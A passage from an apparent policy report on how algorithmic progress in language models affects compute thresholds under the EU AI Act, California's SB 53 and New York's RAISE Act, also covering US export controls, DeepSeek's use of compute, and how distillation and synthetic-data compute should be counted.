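- Engineering that gets more out of particular chips. This work never ends, because the chips keep changing, but it has a ceiling: a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time.
- Better data, including expert-written examples and distillation.
- Changes that make a model more useful without an obvious saving in compute, such as training it to follow instructions, reason at length or work with images.

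Confusing these groups leads to double counting. Suppose a company keeps its chips busy 60% of the time, then buys more, and the added connections between chips reduce the figure to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who calculates compute from the number of chips and assumes they are always busy 60% of the time has already counted that gain as compute. Byrnes suspects that something like this explains a 2025 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that algorithmic progress is about 4-fold a year. Over seven years, that rate would compound to about 16,000-fold. However, Amodei offered it as the current rate and may well think that progress used to be slower.

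As a check, Byrnes divides up the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026. He guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, core algorithms 5, engineering for particular chips 2.5 and data 8. On a logarithmic scale, core algorithms would make up only a quarter of the fall. He chose these guesses to fit a known total, so they show only that his account is possible. He also says he has no experience training language models.

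Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running models of a given quality. One reader objected that distillation should produce a single jump when developers first adopt it, and no further gains unless the method improves. Byrnes replied with an example in which one developer distils a good model into a copy with 100 billion parameters, and another later distils a better model into a copy with 40 billion that scores the same. Running a model at that score now costs less, although the distillation method has not changed. If the better original model owed its advantage to a larger training run, the apparent gain in efficiency would be another effect of compute.

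Readers also questioned the boundaries between the groups. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned entirely from games against itself, so its algorithm produced its training data. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is similarly ambiguous, because the training method requires practice problems that are of little use without it. One of these readers argued that the efficiency gain from such training can still be measured by how much smaller a model with the training can be and still match a model without it.

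Another reader listed 15 innovations in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues never tested. A member of the research team answered that these fall outside the period they set out to explain, which ends in 2023. That is fair, but it means their result is little evidence about progress since then. Byrnes finds it odd that the study comes so close to the earlier total while leaving out methods for long inputs, which should have contributed something, and concludes that it probably contains some small errors.

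### Regulating the three inputs separately

A government can count the operations in a training run without settling any of these disputes, because the count is the same whether the developer's advantage comes from its architecture or its data. The disputes do affect what the government can infer about the finished model from that count.

Algorithms cannot be counted in a similar way. Suppose a law multiplied the compute of every Transformer by 26 to reflect its advantage over an LSTM. The multiplier would be about four times too high for a training run of 10^15 FLOP, and too low for a run of 10^23 FLOP by a factor of roughly 100 or 500, depending on which of the two lines above is right. A multiplier that rose with compute would make more sense, but legislators would have to choose its slope from experiments on models thousands of times smaller than those they want to regulate. They would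 also have to decide how to treat Chinchilla rebalancing, which changes only the model's size and the amount of training text.

Data quality has no agreed scale either, but the origin of data is easier to regulate. A developer can report where its text came from, which models generated part of it and how it selected the rest. How much of a teacher model's compute should count toward its student's total is a separate legal question. A law that set different limits for data and algorithms would be hard to apply to modern filtering, in which a developer trains one model to pick out the web pages that will most improve another. The filter is an algorithm, but it takes compute to run and produces a better dataset.

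Regulators could therefore require separate reports on each input, but they could not reliably determine how much each contributes to a model's capability. The developer can best estimate those contributions, by retraining smaller versions of the model with older methods or data. These estimates would hold only for the scale and tests the developer used.

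## Does limiting compute also limit algorithmic progress?

A government that cannot measure algorithms may still slow their development. Researchers can seldom tell from theory whether a new method will work, so they have to test it by training models, which takes chips. Export controls on chips, or a cap on how much compute each developer may use, could therefore slow algorithmic progress indirectly. How well this works depends on how much compute the experiments need and whether researchers can manage with less.

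### What 36 innovations cost to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, started from two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the three earlier models on which their developers had built. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that these developers had used, from architectures and optimisers to ways of spreading a training run over thousands of chips. For each one he went back to the paper that introduced it and estimated two quantities:

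- total operations, meaning the FLOP used to train all the models in the paper, including those for ablation experiments;
- hardware capacity, meaning the combined speed of the chips in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second.

"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer in 2017, used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 running at full speed could repeat all of that training in about 11 hours.

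| Innovation | Year | Total operations (FLOP) | Hardware capacity (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's training memory among chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| DeepSeek's latent attention | 2024 | 1.56 × 10^23 | Unknown |

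Nine of the 36 innovations, including ZeRO, needed almost no operations. Most of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model. They may still need a large cluster briefly to test whether the method is faster.

Among the other innovations, the number of operations used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). Computing performance per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips do not explain all of the growth. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP and a cluster of about 1,000 H100s.

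Barnett then counted how many innovations would have exceeded various compute caps. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

That conclusion fits the older innovations better than the recent ones. A cap at GPT-2's compute would have allowed 13 of the 15 entries from before 2022 but, taken literally, none of the eight from 2024, seven of which used over 30 times as much compute as GPT-2. The result for eight H100s has a different weakness, because 13 of the 36 entries, including all eight from 2024, have no hardware figure.

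On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to limit how much compute they use, so they may have used much more than they needed. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. They might also turn to other kinds of innovation.

A catalogue drawn from open models also misses any methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have developed and kept secret, often at larger scales. It covers only pre-training, although much recent improvement has come from post-training. It leaves out failed experiments and most later tests of whether a method still helps in large models, so the research used more compute than the catalogue shows. It also counts every innovation equally, so a new way of splitting text into tokens counts as much as the Transformer. Barnett suggests comparing the compute used to develop each innovation with the compute-efficiency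 gain it produced, which would show whether the innovations that could still be developed under a cap are the important ones.

### Cheap to invent, expensive to use

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compute-independent innovations, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs. From published results, it estimates gains of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer, 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts designs and about 5 to 7 for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. It classes all three as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods it studied, such as rotary position encoding and layer normalisation, gave gains of about 1.7 times each. If the paper is right, limiting hardware would hold back the larger gains but leave developers the smaller ones.

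They also trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They measured each gain in training steps. A figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Method | Class | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing data within the attention mechanism | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
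| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods became less harmful in the larger model, but neither beat the standard version. The methods labelled compute-independent lost much of their advantage when the model roughly doubled in size, so the label seems wrong. The experiment tested only two model sizes, both tiny by current standards, so it cannot show how large either group's gains would be in a frontier model.

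Developing the Transformer took little compute, but most of its benefit comes in large training runs. A cap on research compute would probably not have prevented its invention, but a cap on training runs could have kept developers from benefiting much from it. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that growing compute budgets drive most of the measured progress, holding training compute steady would slow that progress even if researchers kept inventing at the same pace.

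### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

A laboratory that is short of chips could hire more people to design better experiments and discard weak ideas before testing them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this can go. They use a standard formula from economics:

research effort = (γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

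Here γ is the weight of compute relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute limits what any number of researchers can achieve.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 by looking at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies greatly increased their compute per employee. With this value of σ, and if compute and labour start with equal weight, a company that lost 90% of its research compute could maintain the same effort with about 2.5 times as many researchers.

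The second version of the model gives almost the opposite answer. It assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, so it replaces compute in the formula with research compute divided by training compute. The largest models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

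The data cannot settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and research compute is largely a guess. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. In the second version, this assumption means the number of large experiments never changes, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

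Even if the second version is right, chip limits might not slow research much. A limit that cut a company's training and research compute by the same proportion would leave the ratio between them unchanged. The company's largest model would be smaller, but the company could run as many experiments near that model's size as before, so it would still improve its methods even as it fell behind in scale.

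When AI systems do the research, a chip limit reduces labour as well as experiments, because in the model the number of AI researchers depends on the inference compute available. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, experimental compute and inference compute as separate possible bottlenecks on better algorithms. Tadepalli's model of self-accelerating research leaves out experimental compute, so its results do not show how much a shortage of experimental compute would slow such research.

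### DeepSeek under export controls

US controls on chip sales to China, in place since October 2022, provide a real test, although nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without them. DeepSeek trained V3, its main model of 2024, on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours. Sanderson and colleagues compare this with the 30.84 million H100-hours used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

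A shortage of chips may have made DeepSeek efficient. Mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic get more out of each chip, and a company with fewer chips has more reason to use them. But part of the 11-fold gap comes from Llama's conservative design, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

DeepSeek also relied heavily on research from places without a chip shortage. Barnett lists 17 innovations in V3, of which DeepSeek developed five. Eleven of the other 12 came from outside China. For example, researchers in the United States and France had published a method for predicting several tokens at once. Their experiments used 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, and DeepSeek used less than half as much compute on its own version.

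DeepSeek's own innovations also took substantial compute to develop. Four of the five took roughly 10^23 FLOP each, and all five together took about 5.4 × 10^23, or a sixth of the compute for V3's final training run. DeepSeek had this much compute despite the controls. V3 therefore suggests that the controls left DeepSeek with enough chips for research, but it is poor evidence of what a laboratory could invent with very little compute.

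Scarcity also seems to have held the company back. DeepSeek's chief executive said its problem had never been money, but bans on advanced chips. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model made by applying reinforcement learning to V3 instead of training a larger base model. By Scher's estimate, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, took only about 15% more training compute than V3, while the compute for the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. This is what we would expect from a lab that could improve its methods but couldn't get enough chips for much larger runs, though DeepSeek may have had other reasons to keep building on V3.

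Other Chinese laboratories are a less useful test because they were renting advanced chips abroad. Ryan Fedasiuk, a policy researcher, told Hindustan Times that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand, as the White House had stated. The newsletter ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Anyone who assumed that these laboratories had only the chips they could legally buy in China would overestimate how much their algorithms contributed to their models' performance.

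### The US rule on rented computing power

A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended export controls to rented chips. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know gives, or will give, a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from several other countries. Data centres already renting out more than this amount have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

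The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which for a single chip is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. BIS has used this measure since October 2023, when it set a limit of 4,800 for individual chips (Mondaq, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment*, 2023). An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and the new limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

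The limit therefore applies to the speed of the hardware, regardless of what the customer does with it or for how long. A cluster of 760 H100s has a capacity of about 750,000 TFLOP/s, while the highest figure Barnett found for any innovation in his catalogue was about 480,000. DeepSeek used about 10^23 operations on each of its larger innovations. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, such a cluster could perform that many in under five days, but training V3 itself would take about five months. The rule thus constrains large training runs, and serving models to many users, much more tightly than it constrains testing one new method.

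The limit may be looser still for research, because BIS adds up capacity across data centres only if they are "linked", meaning that they share computing resources or workloads. A large training run needs chips that work together, but a laboratory could run separate experiments in unconnected data centres and probably keep each centre below the limit. That would matter less if experiments keep growing at the rate Barnett found, since the median innovation of 2028 would then need more hardware than the limit allows.

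ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of what its companies can use to train their most advanced models. Each 10 percentage points of this rented compute that the rule stops would put China's frontier compute a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. These rough model estimates cover only compute. The delay in capability would probably be shorter, because Chinese developers can distil American models and copy proven methods.

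The rule's effect depends heavily on enforcement. BIS will decide licences case by case, and the rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest content. The operator of the two largest data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state where most of this renting takes place, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If BIS reads the exemption generously, much of that capacity could remain available. The rule also does not currently cover data centres inside the United States. The US has also loosened some chip controls. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China.

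ChinaTalk also raises the possibility that Chinese laboratories will respond by trying harder to steal model weights and learn about American companies' algorithms. The November rule does little to prevent this. It removed an earlier export control on the weights of advanced models, although the government had already said it would not enforce that control.

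## What does algorithmic progress do to a compute threshold?

A compute threshold stays fixed until somebody changes it, while better methods keep making the models just below it more capable. Suppose some dangerous capability, such as substantial help with cyberattacks, takes 10^25 FLOP of training today, the EU's threshold. The table shows how much compute that capability would take later at three rates of algorithmic progress within the range of published estimates. The last column uses Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million for 10^25 operations and assumes chips get no cheaper.

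| Fall in compute per year | After one year | After two years | After three years | Computing cost after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | $260,000 |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^22 | $7,000 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^19 | $32 |

The calculation assumes a constant rate of progress. That is hard to believe in the bottom row, where a single H100 running at full speed could do the training in about 13 hours. Several of the trend lines behind the rate of 60 span only a few months. The top row doesn't rely on such an optimistic assumption, yet it still puts the compute needed for the capability 27 times below the threshold and within a university department's budget.

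A large developer who stays just under the threshold also gains. If frontier methods improve threefold a year, a training run of slightly less than 10^25 FLOP three years from now would match a run of about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. This estimate is less certain than those in the table because it depends on frontier progress, which is much harder to measure than catch-up progress.

### Hooker's case against thresholds

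Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research arm, argued in a 2024 essay that compute thresholds, as governments were using them, would probably fail to reduce risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which summarises the argument for policymakers, says that thresholds work well in medicine and aviation because the measured quantity is clearly and directly related to the harm. Examples include thresholds for low birth weight and for the risk that an aircraft hits an obstacle near an airport. Training compute is only loosely related to harm. Capability also depends on data quality, fine-tuning and architecture, and for some tasks models get worse as compute grows. Risk also depends on how people deploy a model and how much work its developer has put into safety. Cohere adds that a threshold gives developers a reason to game the count, and that a threshold set above all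 existing models may divert attention from present harms.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares parameters, while the laws count operations. Cohere points out that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which comes from a research institute in Abu Dhabi and has more than 20 times as many parameters. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, and the institute trained Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, a fivefold gap. Both models are also below 10^25, so neither the EU nor California would treat them differently.

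Still, a fivefold saving between September 2023 and April 2024 is large, and Hooker's prediction that fixed thresholds would go out of date follows directly from algorithmic progress. Cohere's suggestions include thresholds that move over time and clearer rules for counting operations. Cohere had a commercial interest in the debate, because it would have to comply with such laws if its models grew large enough.

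Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that a threshold is only a first filter. Heim and Koessler think Hooker's paper raises relevant problems but misses this function and misdescribes the laws that rely on it. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, adds that without a filter every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, which the largest companies could afford and many start-ups could not. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, can be measured only after release.

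In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised much the same doubt as Hooker when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold. He asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which has a compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

The reply deals well with harmless models that the filter selects, because the tests will clear them and the developer loses only some time and money. It does not help with dangerous models below the threshold, because developers do not have to test them, and algorithmic progress mostly produces errors of this second kind. Transformer's argument therefore holds best for the first appearance of a new capability, which has usually come from the developers with the most compute. Even this pattern is less dependable than it was in 2024, since OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less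 compute than GPT-4.5. The article leaves open whether governments should raise or lower thresholds in the long run.

### Raise it or lower it?

Governments could lower the threshold at the pace of algorithmic progress so that it still corresponds to the same capability. But Heim and Koessler explain that the better methods that justify a lower threshold also let many more developers reach that capability. A law meant for a handful of rich companies would then cover start-ups and universities too, and the regulator would have to supervise them all. Raising the threshold would keep the law focused on the leading models, but it would leave out models that are as capable as last year's leading ones and much cheaper to train.

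If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a threshold that tracks a fixed capability would fall from 10^25 to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in three years. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold that keeps pace with those runs would rise to between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP over the same period. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of at least 1,700.

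If the EU kept lowering its systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 FLOP, it would soon reach the threshold for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, about what a developer needs to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The systemic-risk threshold would reach that level in two years if it fell tenfold a year, and in a little over four years if it fell threefold a year. Nearly every general-purpose model on the market would then be classified as having systemic risk.

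*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of training becoming cheaper through better algorithms or chips. More developers can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher level with the same budget (the performance effect). If efficiency improves tenfold, a firm with $700,000 can train what used to cost $7 million, and a firm with $7 million can train what would have cost $70 million. The firm with more money stays ahead and will probably discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. A regulator would lower the threshold to respond to the access effect and raise it to respond to the performance effect, so a single threshold cannot address both.

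Heim and Koessler add several reasons the threshold need not fall as fast as algorithms improve. Society may get better at handling a given capability, for instance because defenders use AI to find and fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit. The number of people who want to misuse models may change for reasons unrelated to AI. Regulators also set today's thresholds partly out of caution, because nobody knew what models of that size could do. If tests show that such models are fairly harmless, regulators can raise the threshold. The threshold should therefore fall no faster than algorithms improve, and possibly more slowly.

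Cheaper chips create a different problem. The number of operations a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years for chips used in machine learning. This lets more companies train a model with 10^25 FLOP, without making such a model any more dangerous. A regulator might raise the threshold simply to spare the smaller companies, but Heim and Koessler point out that the regulator would then be accepting more risk.

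Lowering the threshold would also bring in old models that raise little concern. The EU would have to lower its threshold to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to cover DeepSeek-V3. That would also cover Falcon 180B, but not Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon. Falcon was trained with a lot of compute but with 2023 methods, so no single compute threshold can sort models of different ages by capability. A law could apply the lower threshold only to models trained after a set date, but developers would then face a different threshold for each year's models.

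### Article 51(3) and the Commission's review

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary", in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", so that it reflects the state of the art. The Commission can do this without a new law, by a delegated act that Parliament and the Council normally have three months to reject, but it has to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold.

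The Act is ambiguous about that. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to keep covering the same capabilities. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, without specifying a date. Heim and Koessler conclude that the Act arguably targets whichever models are most advanced at the time, and that the threshold should follow them. As compute grows, that would usually mean raising it. They also suspect that the reference to hardware efficiency rests on a misunderstanding, since better chips change who can afford a training run but not what it produces. Article 51(3) also omits two factors they consider crucial, improved knowledge of the risks and society's ability to cope with them.

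The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published outside experts' advice on the threshold in October 2025. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP, so that it covers roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue that at 10^25 it would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range to be much use to a regulator deciding how many staff to hire. The advice does not represent the Commission's position. Heim co-wrote it, so it is not fully independent of the earlier work.

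Erben and colleagues considered three ways to keep the threshold up to date:

- A formula could tie it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. This needs no decision by officials, but developers could not be sure in advance whether the law would cover them, leading companies might time their disclosures to influence the number, and the formula would ignore better algorithms.
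- Officials could review it at set intervals. Everyone would know the timetable, though a breakthrough might come just after a review.
- A permanent expert body could assess it continuously. The researchers lean towards this option, because the staff would build up expertise, and they also suggest formal reviews twice a year.

Heim and Koessler wanted the US government to check its threshold at least every couple of months. The measurements are probably too imprecise to justify checking that often. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year, they improve by a factor of about 1.5 in two months, and if they improve 3-fold a year, by a factor of 1.2. Erben and colleagues found that the two standard ways of calculating training compute, one based on the model's size and data and the other on chip usage, differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. But a yearly review could leave the threshold out of date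 by a factor of 3 to 10.

Erben and colleagues' case for raising the threshold assumes that training compute is growing faster than algorithms are improving, though they acknowledge considerable uncertainty about this. The assumption held on the 2024 estimate that algorithms improve 2.7-fold a year, since compute grows four- to fivefold a year. It is now less secure, because most later estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than the growth in compute, including Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold. Erben and colleagues warn that algorithms could outpace compute, in which case the threshold might have to come down.

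The later estimates mostly measure catch-up progress, so they do little to weaken a threshold meant only to identify the leading models. They do imply that equivalent models trained with less compute would soon fall below it. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, a capability that first took 10^27 FLOP would take less than 10^26 after about a year. Erben and colleagues would leave such models to other tools and lower the threshold only as a last resort. The main alternative in the Act is designation, which lets the Commission use the criteria in Annex XIII to declare that a model poses systemic risk, whatever its compute.

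Conversely, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it notifies the provider. If it refuses, they apply from the day the model met the threshold. Together, the two procedures could correct most of the errors caused by an outdated threshold, but both require a separate decision for each model, which the threshold was meant to avoid.

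The Commission has not yet changed the threshold, as far as its own publications show. Its copy of Article 51, consolidated to July 2026, still gives 10^25. In February, LexisNexis reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) that a review of the compute threshold was among the year's priorities, based on an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex. The note put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models were likely to exceed 10^25 in the following months. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers who break the rules for general-purpose models, so the choice of threshold now has financial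 consequences.

### California and New York

California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definition of a frontier model every year but can only recommend changes. The legislature would have to pass an amendment, which is slower than the EU's procedure but leaves the decision with elected politicians. SB 53 is also clearer than the EU Act about which way the threshold should move, because the department must keep the definition applying to models at the frontier of AI development. While the largest training runs keep growing, that favors a higher threshold. A model that matches last year's best models with a tenth of the compute is not at the frontier, so the review is unlikely to bring it under the law.

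New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, had a threshold that would rise without any review. Apart from distilled models, which had a separate rule, the act covered only models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost condition would set the limit. If chips kept improving at the rate Heim and Koessler report, $100 million would buy twice as many operations after 2.1 years, and developers could train with up to 2.9 × 10^26 operations before the law covered them.

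Algorithmic progress would add to that. If methods improved threefold a year over the same period, the largest exempt model would be as capable as one trained today with about 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP, or 20 times the present limit. A cost condition protects small firms, but it also makes the capability of exempt models rise faster. California's revenue test protects small firms without this side effect because it depends on the company's size rather than the price of the training run.

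### Computing after the training ends

Developers can also improve a model's answers without adding to its training compute, by letting it compute for longer on each query. A model needs about two operations per active parameter to produce one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 7.4 × 10^10 operations, and a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 3.7 × 10^13 operations. If a model of the same size reasons for 50,000 tokens before it answers, it uses about a hundred times as many operations and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. The extra reasoning doesn't change the model's training compute, so its position relative to the threshold stays the same.

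Transformer suggests that laws could also count inference compute. But one of the main advantages of counting training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training, when it cannot yet know how long customers will let the model reason. The same model might also fall on either side of the limit depending on the customer's budget. A regulator could more easily ask for the longest reasoning that the developer allows or uses in its own tests, but this is a product setting and would change often.

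Some inference takes place during training, and whether a legal definition includes it can greatly change the amount of compute counted. When AlphaGo Zero played Go against itself, it searched through possible continuations before each move and then learned from the result. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and the learning about 10^11. A regulator that counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation. Reinforcement learning for language models is similar, since the model writes many attempts at a problem and the training program adjusts the weights according to which ones succeeded. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to generate these attempts, because the attempts depend on the model's current state and are of little use for training another model.

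Even a complete count of compute may understate how much post-training improves a model. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's training compute on post-training, far above the 1% or so that was usual before. By that estimate, post-training added about a quarter to the compute used in pre-training, and the model became much better at mathematics and programming. They also propose that developers need not track in detail any operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, so a similar improvement that used slightly less compute could go without detailed tracking.

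Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds would stop working altogether if developers kept reusing old base models and improved them mainly in this way. They saw no sign of this shift in 2025, because training compute was still growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has since found that recent gains come increasingly from post-training and inference, so the possibility deserves more weight than they gave it.

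The EU's rule for companies that modify someone else's model has a similar gap. Such a company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. DeepSeek used about a quarter of the original compute to turn its own V3, an ordinary language model, into R1, one of the leading reasoning models of its day. Another company doing the same work would have stayed below the limit.

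### Counting the teacher

Distillation and synthetic data make it unclear whose computation a threshold should include. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

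Under the guidelines, a distilled model's total includes the compute used for the original model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The same applies to quantised models, which store each weight in fewer bits so that they are cheaper to run. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and then distils it into a small one with another 5 × 10^23. The small model's own training uses a twentieth of the EU's threshold, but its legal total of 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP is above the threshold.

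This rule removes part of the drift. Some catch-up progress is distillation, and where the regulator adds the teacher's compute, the legal count does not fall even though the student's own training takes little compute. The rule is easiest to apply when the same company trained both models. A developer who trains on the answers of a competitor's model usually does not know how much compute that model took, and the competitor may not want to disclose it.

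It can also cover too much. A model small enough to run on a phone could have a legal total above 10^25 because of its teacher, while being far less capable than that teacher. Erben and colleagues describe a related problem with merging, where a developer combines two separately trained models into one. Adding their compute together would double the count, but the merged model is not as capable as one trained with twice the compute. Providers of such models would have to use the procedure for contesting the presumption of systemic risk.

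PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that providers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, along with pre-training and fine-tuning compute. This follows recital 111 of the Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

Erben and colleagues had proposed a narrower rule that would count computation that directly updates the model's weights or produces training material specific to the model's current state. It would leave out computation used to make datasets that other developers could reuse. They illustrate this with Tülu 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers collected answers from several other models, had GPT-4o grade them, and trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. The collecting and grading would not count, because the resulting dataset could train other models too. The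 final training would count, including the calculation of how likely Tülu was to give each answer.

The choice can determine whether the law covers a model. If a company uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to generate text and 2 × 10^24 to train a model on it, the Commission's rule gives 1.1 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The narrower rule gives 2 × 10^24 if the text is reusable, so a company could avoid the threshold by moving computation from training to data preparation. The Commission's rule prevents this, but it could count the same computation several times if many models share a dataset. Erben and colleagues expect any definition to encourage designs that meet its wording but not its purpose, and think regulators will have to revise the counting rules frequently, as well as the threshold.

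## Could effective compute or another measure replace the compute count?

Regulators could stop revising the operation count and use a measure that rises automatically when algorithms improve. The obvious candidate is effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the efficiency of the developer's methods relative to a reference method. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP using methods four times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover this model if it applied to effective compute, but not if it applied to training compute alone. Heim and Koessler call the metric highly promising, but in 2024 they advised regulators not to use it yet.

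### Why Heim and Koessler advised against it

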